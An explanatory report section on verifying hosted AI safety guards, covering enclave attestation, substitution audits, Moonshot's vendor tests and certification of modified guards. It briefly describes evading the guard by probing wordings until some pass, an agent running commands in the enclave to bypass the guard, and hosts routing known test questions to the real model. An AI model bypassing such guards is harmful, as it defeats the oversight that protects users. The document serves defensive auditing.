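1. The developer puts the guard and its settings into a public "wrapper" program that controls everything going into and out of the agent.
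2. The protected environment loads the wrapper and records its measurement.
3. The developer adds the agent itself. The measurement doesn't cover the agent, so its prompts can stay secret.
4. A user sends a message, and the wrapper runs the agent and the guard to produce a response.
5. The environment signs a document that contains the measurement and a hash of the message and response.
6. The user's software checks the signature, compares the measurement with one computed from the public wrapper, and confirms that the hash matches the conversation.

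Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's enclaves. They tried it with Llama Guard 3-8B and with a fact-checking program. The protected version was 34 percent slower on average. A check by Llama Guard, for example, took 547 milliseconds instead of 421. Signing added about 100 milliseconds, and the user's verification took five.

The machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as the small one that would otherwise have been enough. That comes to about $140 a month instead of $8, which most companies could afford for a single agent.

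They also simulated tampering by changing a line of the guard's code ten times, a byte of the signed document 100 times and the agent's response 100 times. Verification failed every time. This shows that they built the checks correctly, but it is weaker evidence of how the checks would hold up against a skilled attacker, because any change to hashed or signed material should cause a mismatch.

In the Llama Guard experiment, the guard ran outside the protected environment. The wrapper sent each message to Llama Guard through OpenRouter, an outside service, so the signed document proved that the wrapper made the call but not which weights produced the answer. If D in the invented case used this system and called C for its checks, D's users could confirm that D had consulted C but would learn nothing about B's conversion or C's template. To close this gap, C would have to run the guard on its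 own protected hardware and sign the verdicts. Cai and colleagues' figures suggest that this would reduce a busy host's capacity by only a few percent.

Llama Guard caught 54 percent of the unsafe items in the experiment, so nearly half could have received a "safe" verdict with a valid proof. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to present such a proof as proof of safety. They add that a malicious developer could test wording against the public guard until some got through, and that an agent able to run commands inside the enclave might bypass the guard. To address the bypass, they propose letting developers add only prompts, not executable code.

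Because the wrapper is public, anyone can also check whether it fails open when the guard's verdict is garbled.

C's secret template needs a slightly different arrangement. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes a similar system for public agencies that use AI to help score grant applications. The signed record identifies the model, scoring rubric, prompt template and exact input, but applicants never see the rubric. C could likewise give D a hash of its template and show the text only to an auditor. D would then notice any change to the template without being able to read it.

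If C had kept signed records of this kind, anyone investigating the user's injury would know which file and template had handled the message, and could confirm that nobody had edited D's log. The records wouldn't show why the guard had missed the message.

### Auditing a host from outside

If C doesn't offer signed records, D has to infer from C's answers what C is running. Cai and colleagues tested ways to catch hosts that secretly serve a cheaper model than the one they advertise. Most of the methods failed when the substitute was an 8-bit version of the advertised model.

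Classifiers trained on 10,000 texts from each version of four general models did no better than chance at telling the versions apart. The same approach can tell unrelated models apart about 98 percent of the time. The versions also scored almost the same on standard exams. On MMLU, for example, Llama-3-70B scored 78.2 percent and its 8-bit version 77.8. A statistical comparison of many answers sometimes worked for the larger models, but it did no better than chance when only a fifth of the answers came from the substitute. Word-for-word comparison didn't work either. With randomness turned off, none of 100 answers from various hosts exactly matched the answer from a local copy of the model, probably because of hardware and software differences.

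A dishonest host can also recognize well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

Cai and colleagues found that the probabilities a model assigns to each word are stronger evidence than the words themselves, and the strongest available without special hardware, though the probabilities vary a little between machines. In March 2025, four of the eleven providers surveyed in the study did not release any of these probabilities.

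This evidence comes from chatbots, and a guard might be easier to audit in one respect. D can download A's file and the most popular 4-bit version, and collect 100 messages on which the two disagree. C's verdicts on these messages should mostly match A's if C is running A's file with A's template, and mostly differ if C is running the 4-bit version. A different template, software version or batch could also change the verdicts on such borderline messages, so a mismatch would show only that something about C's service differs from A's guard, but it would give D a reason to ask C about it. If C returned the probability of "unsafe" with each verdict, D could probably learn as much from fewer messages.

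More recent audits cover subtler substitutions. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) presents a test for relays, services that pass requests on to other companies' models. The test covers 16 models and includes a method for estimating the share of requests a relay diverts to a substitute. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) concerns hosts that may supply less reasoning than the customer bought. A host of gpt-oss-safeguard could save money that way without changing the weights, because the guard reasons before it gives a verdict.

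### Moonshot AI's public checks

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open Kimi models, tests the companies that host them and publishes the results by name. Users had complained that Kimi K2 was unreliable on some services when it had to call a tool, such as a search function. Moonshot's *K2 Vendor Verifier* describes a test that uses 4,000 requests to check whether each host's model calls tools in the same cases as Moonshot's own service, and reports the agreement as an F1 score. Moonshot ran its own service several times to see how much the score varied by chance. For the Kimi K2 Thinking version, the average was 76 percent and the lowest 75.8, so Moonshot set the pass mark at 73.

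On 15 November 2025, 11 of 13 outside deployments of that model passed. For another version, Kimi K2 0905, 12 of 14 passed. One of the two that failed made 644 tool calls, compared with 1,274 for Moonshot's service.

Moonshot also counted how many tool calls had the correct format. Six of the 12 deployments that passed on Kimi K2 0905 got the format right only 72 to 76 percent of the time, while one that failed got it right every time. A developer who tests hosts of a guard model should report wrong verdicts and unreadable outputs separately, because a host could do well on one and badly on the other.

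A bad score doesn't prove that a host cheated. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to match Moonshot AI's results for its Kimi models using vLLM, a program for running models. It advises people to use copies of the models with updated chat templates, so at least part of the problem seems to have come from the model's own published files. Moonshot's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces many complaints about benchmark scores to incorrect settings for how the model chooses its next word.

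That page introduced a broader set of six tests in April 2026. They begin by checking that the host enforces the right settings, and they include long answers, which can reveal damage from quantization that doesn't show up in short ones. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so they can fix problems before customers use them, and it has promised a public leaderboard.

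A guard's developer could copy this for much less money. Llama 3.1 finished MMLU on one graphics processor in under eight minutes, so a guard that writes only a word or two per message should process several thousand messages in a similar time. Labelling would take longer. If two people each spent a minute on each of 3,500 messages, they would need about 117 hours in total, much of it spent reading disturbing material.

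Moonshot has a conflict of interest, because it sells access to Kimi and gains when other hosts score badly. Its newsletter *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) promotes the company's own service alongside the results. Outsiders can at least repeat part of the work, since Moonshot has published the test program and half of the requests. Keeping the other half private is sensible, because a host that had every request could prepare for the test. Anyone can also run EvalScope's adaptation, *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, against a host.

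### Who would run the tests and pay for them

No single party in the invented case is well placed to do all the testing. A knows best what the guard should catch and could publish a labelled set of messages with each release. B could then run an acceptance test in an evening at almost no cost. Without such a set, an unpaid B is unlikely to label hundreds of messages and can't realistically be expected to.

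C should pay to test the exact combination of file and template that it sells. At the earlier figure of $2,000 a test and 50 customers, testing four releases a year would cost $160 per customer. Running the test on protected hardware would stop C from altering the score, but somebody else should choose the messages because C would be testing its own product.

D could send 200 labelled messages a month to C through its ordinary account, mixed in with real traffic so that C couldn't recognize the test. This would reveal a collapse but not a loss of 2 points.

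A repository could test derivatives when their makers can't or won't. Duddu and colleagues describe a Hugging Face utility that lets a trusted certifier compute certain scores for a model and sign the result. Recall on a fixed set of messages is easy to compute, so it avoids their objection that the utility covers only what the certifier can compute. Many derivatives have hardly any users, so testing every upload would be wasteful. The repository could start with the most downloaded conversions of each guard and pay for the tests as part of running the site.

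### Certifying derivatives

A signed score of this kind comes close to a certificate for a modified guard, and other proposals add more of what a certificate would need. Duddu and colleagues' system accepts statements from outside certifiers about which datasets and measuring programs to trust. In the *Attestable Audits* protocol, an auditor and a regulator agree on the test beforehand. Jin and colleagues want users to demand proofs for "best-practice" open guards, and leave researchers and the wider community to decide which guards qualify. None of the three sets out a scheme for certifying modified guards.

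Such a scheme would have to decide how much recall a derivative may lose, which Jin and colleagues' proof doesn't address. A 3-point loss might be acceptable for a gaming forum but too large for a crisis line, so a certificate that stated the measured rates would be more useful than a simple pass. The certificate would also need an expiry date, because people find new ways to phrase dangerous requests, and a guard's recall on last year's messages may overstate how well it catches current ones.

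A certifier that depends on fees from hosts has a reason to be lenient, and hosts could choose the certifier with the easiest test. Publishing failures as well as passes, as Moonshot does, would make both harder to hide.

A certificate should also name the template and software used in the test. If B had obtained a certificate for its 4-bit file with A's template, that certificate would not have covered the service C sold to D, and C would have needed its own.
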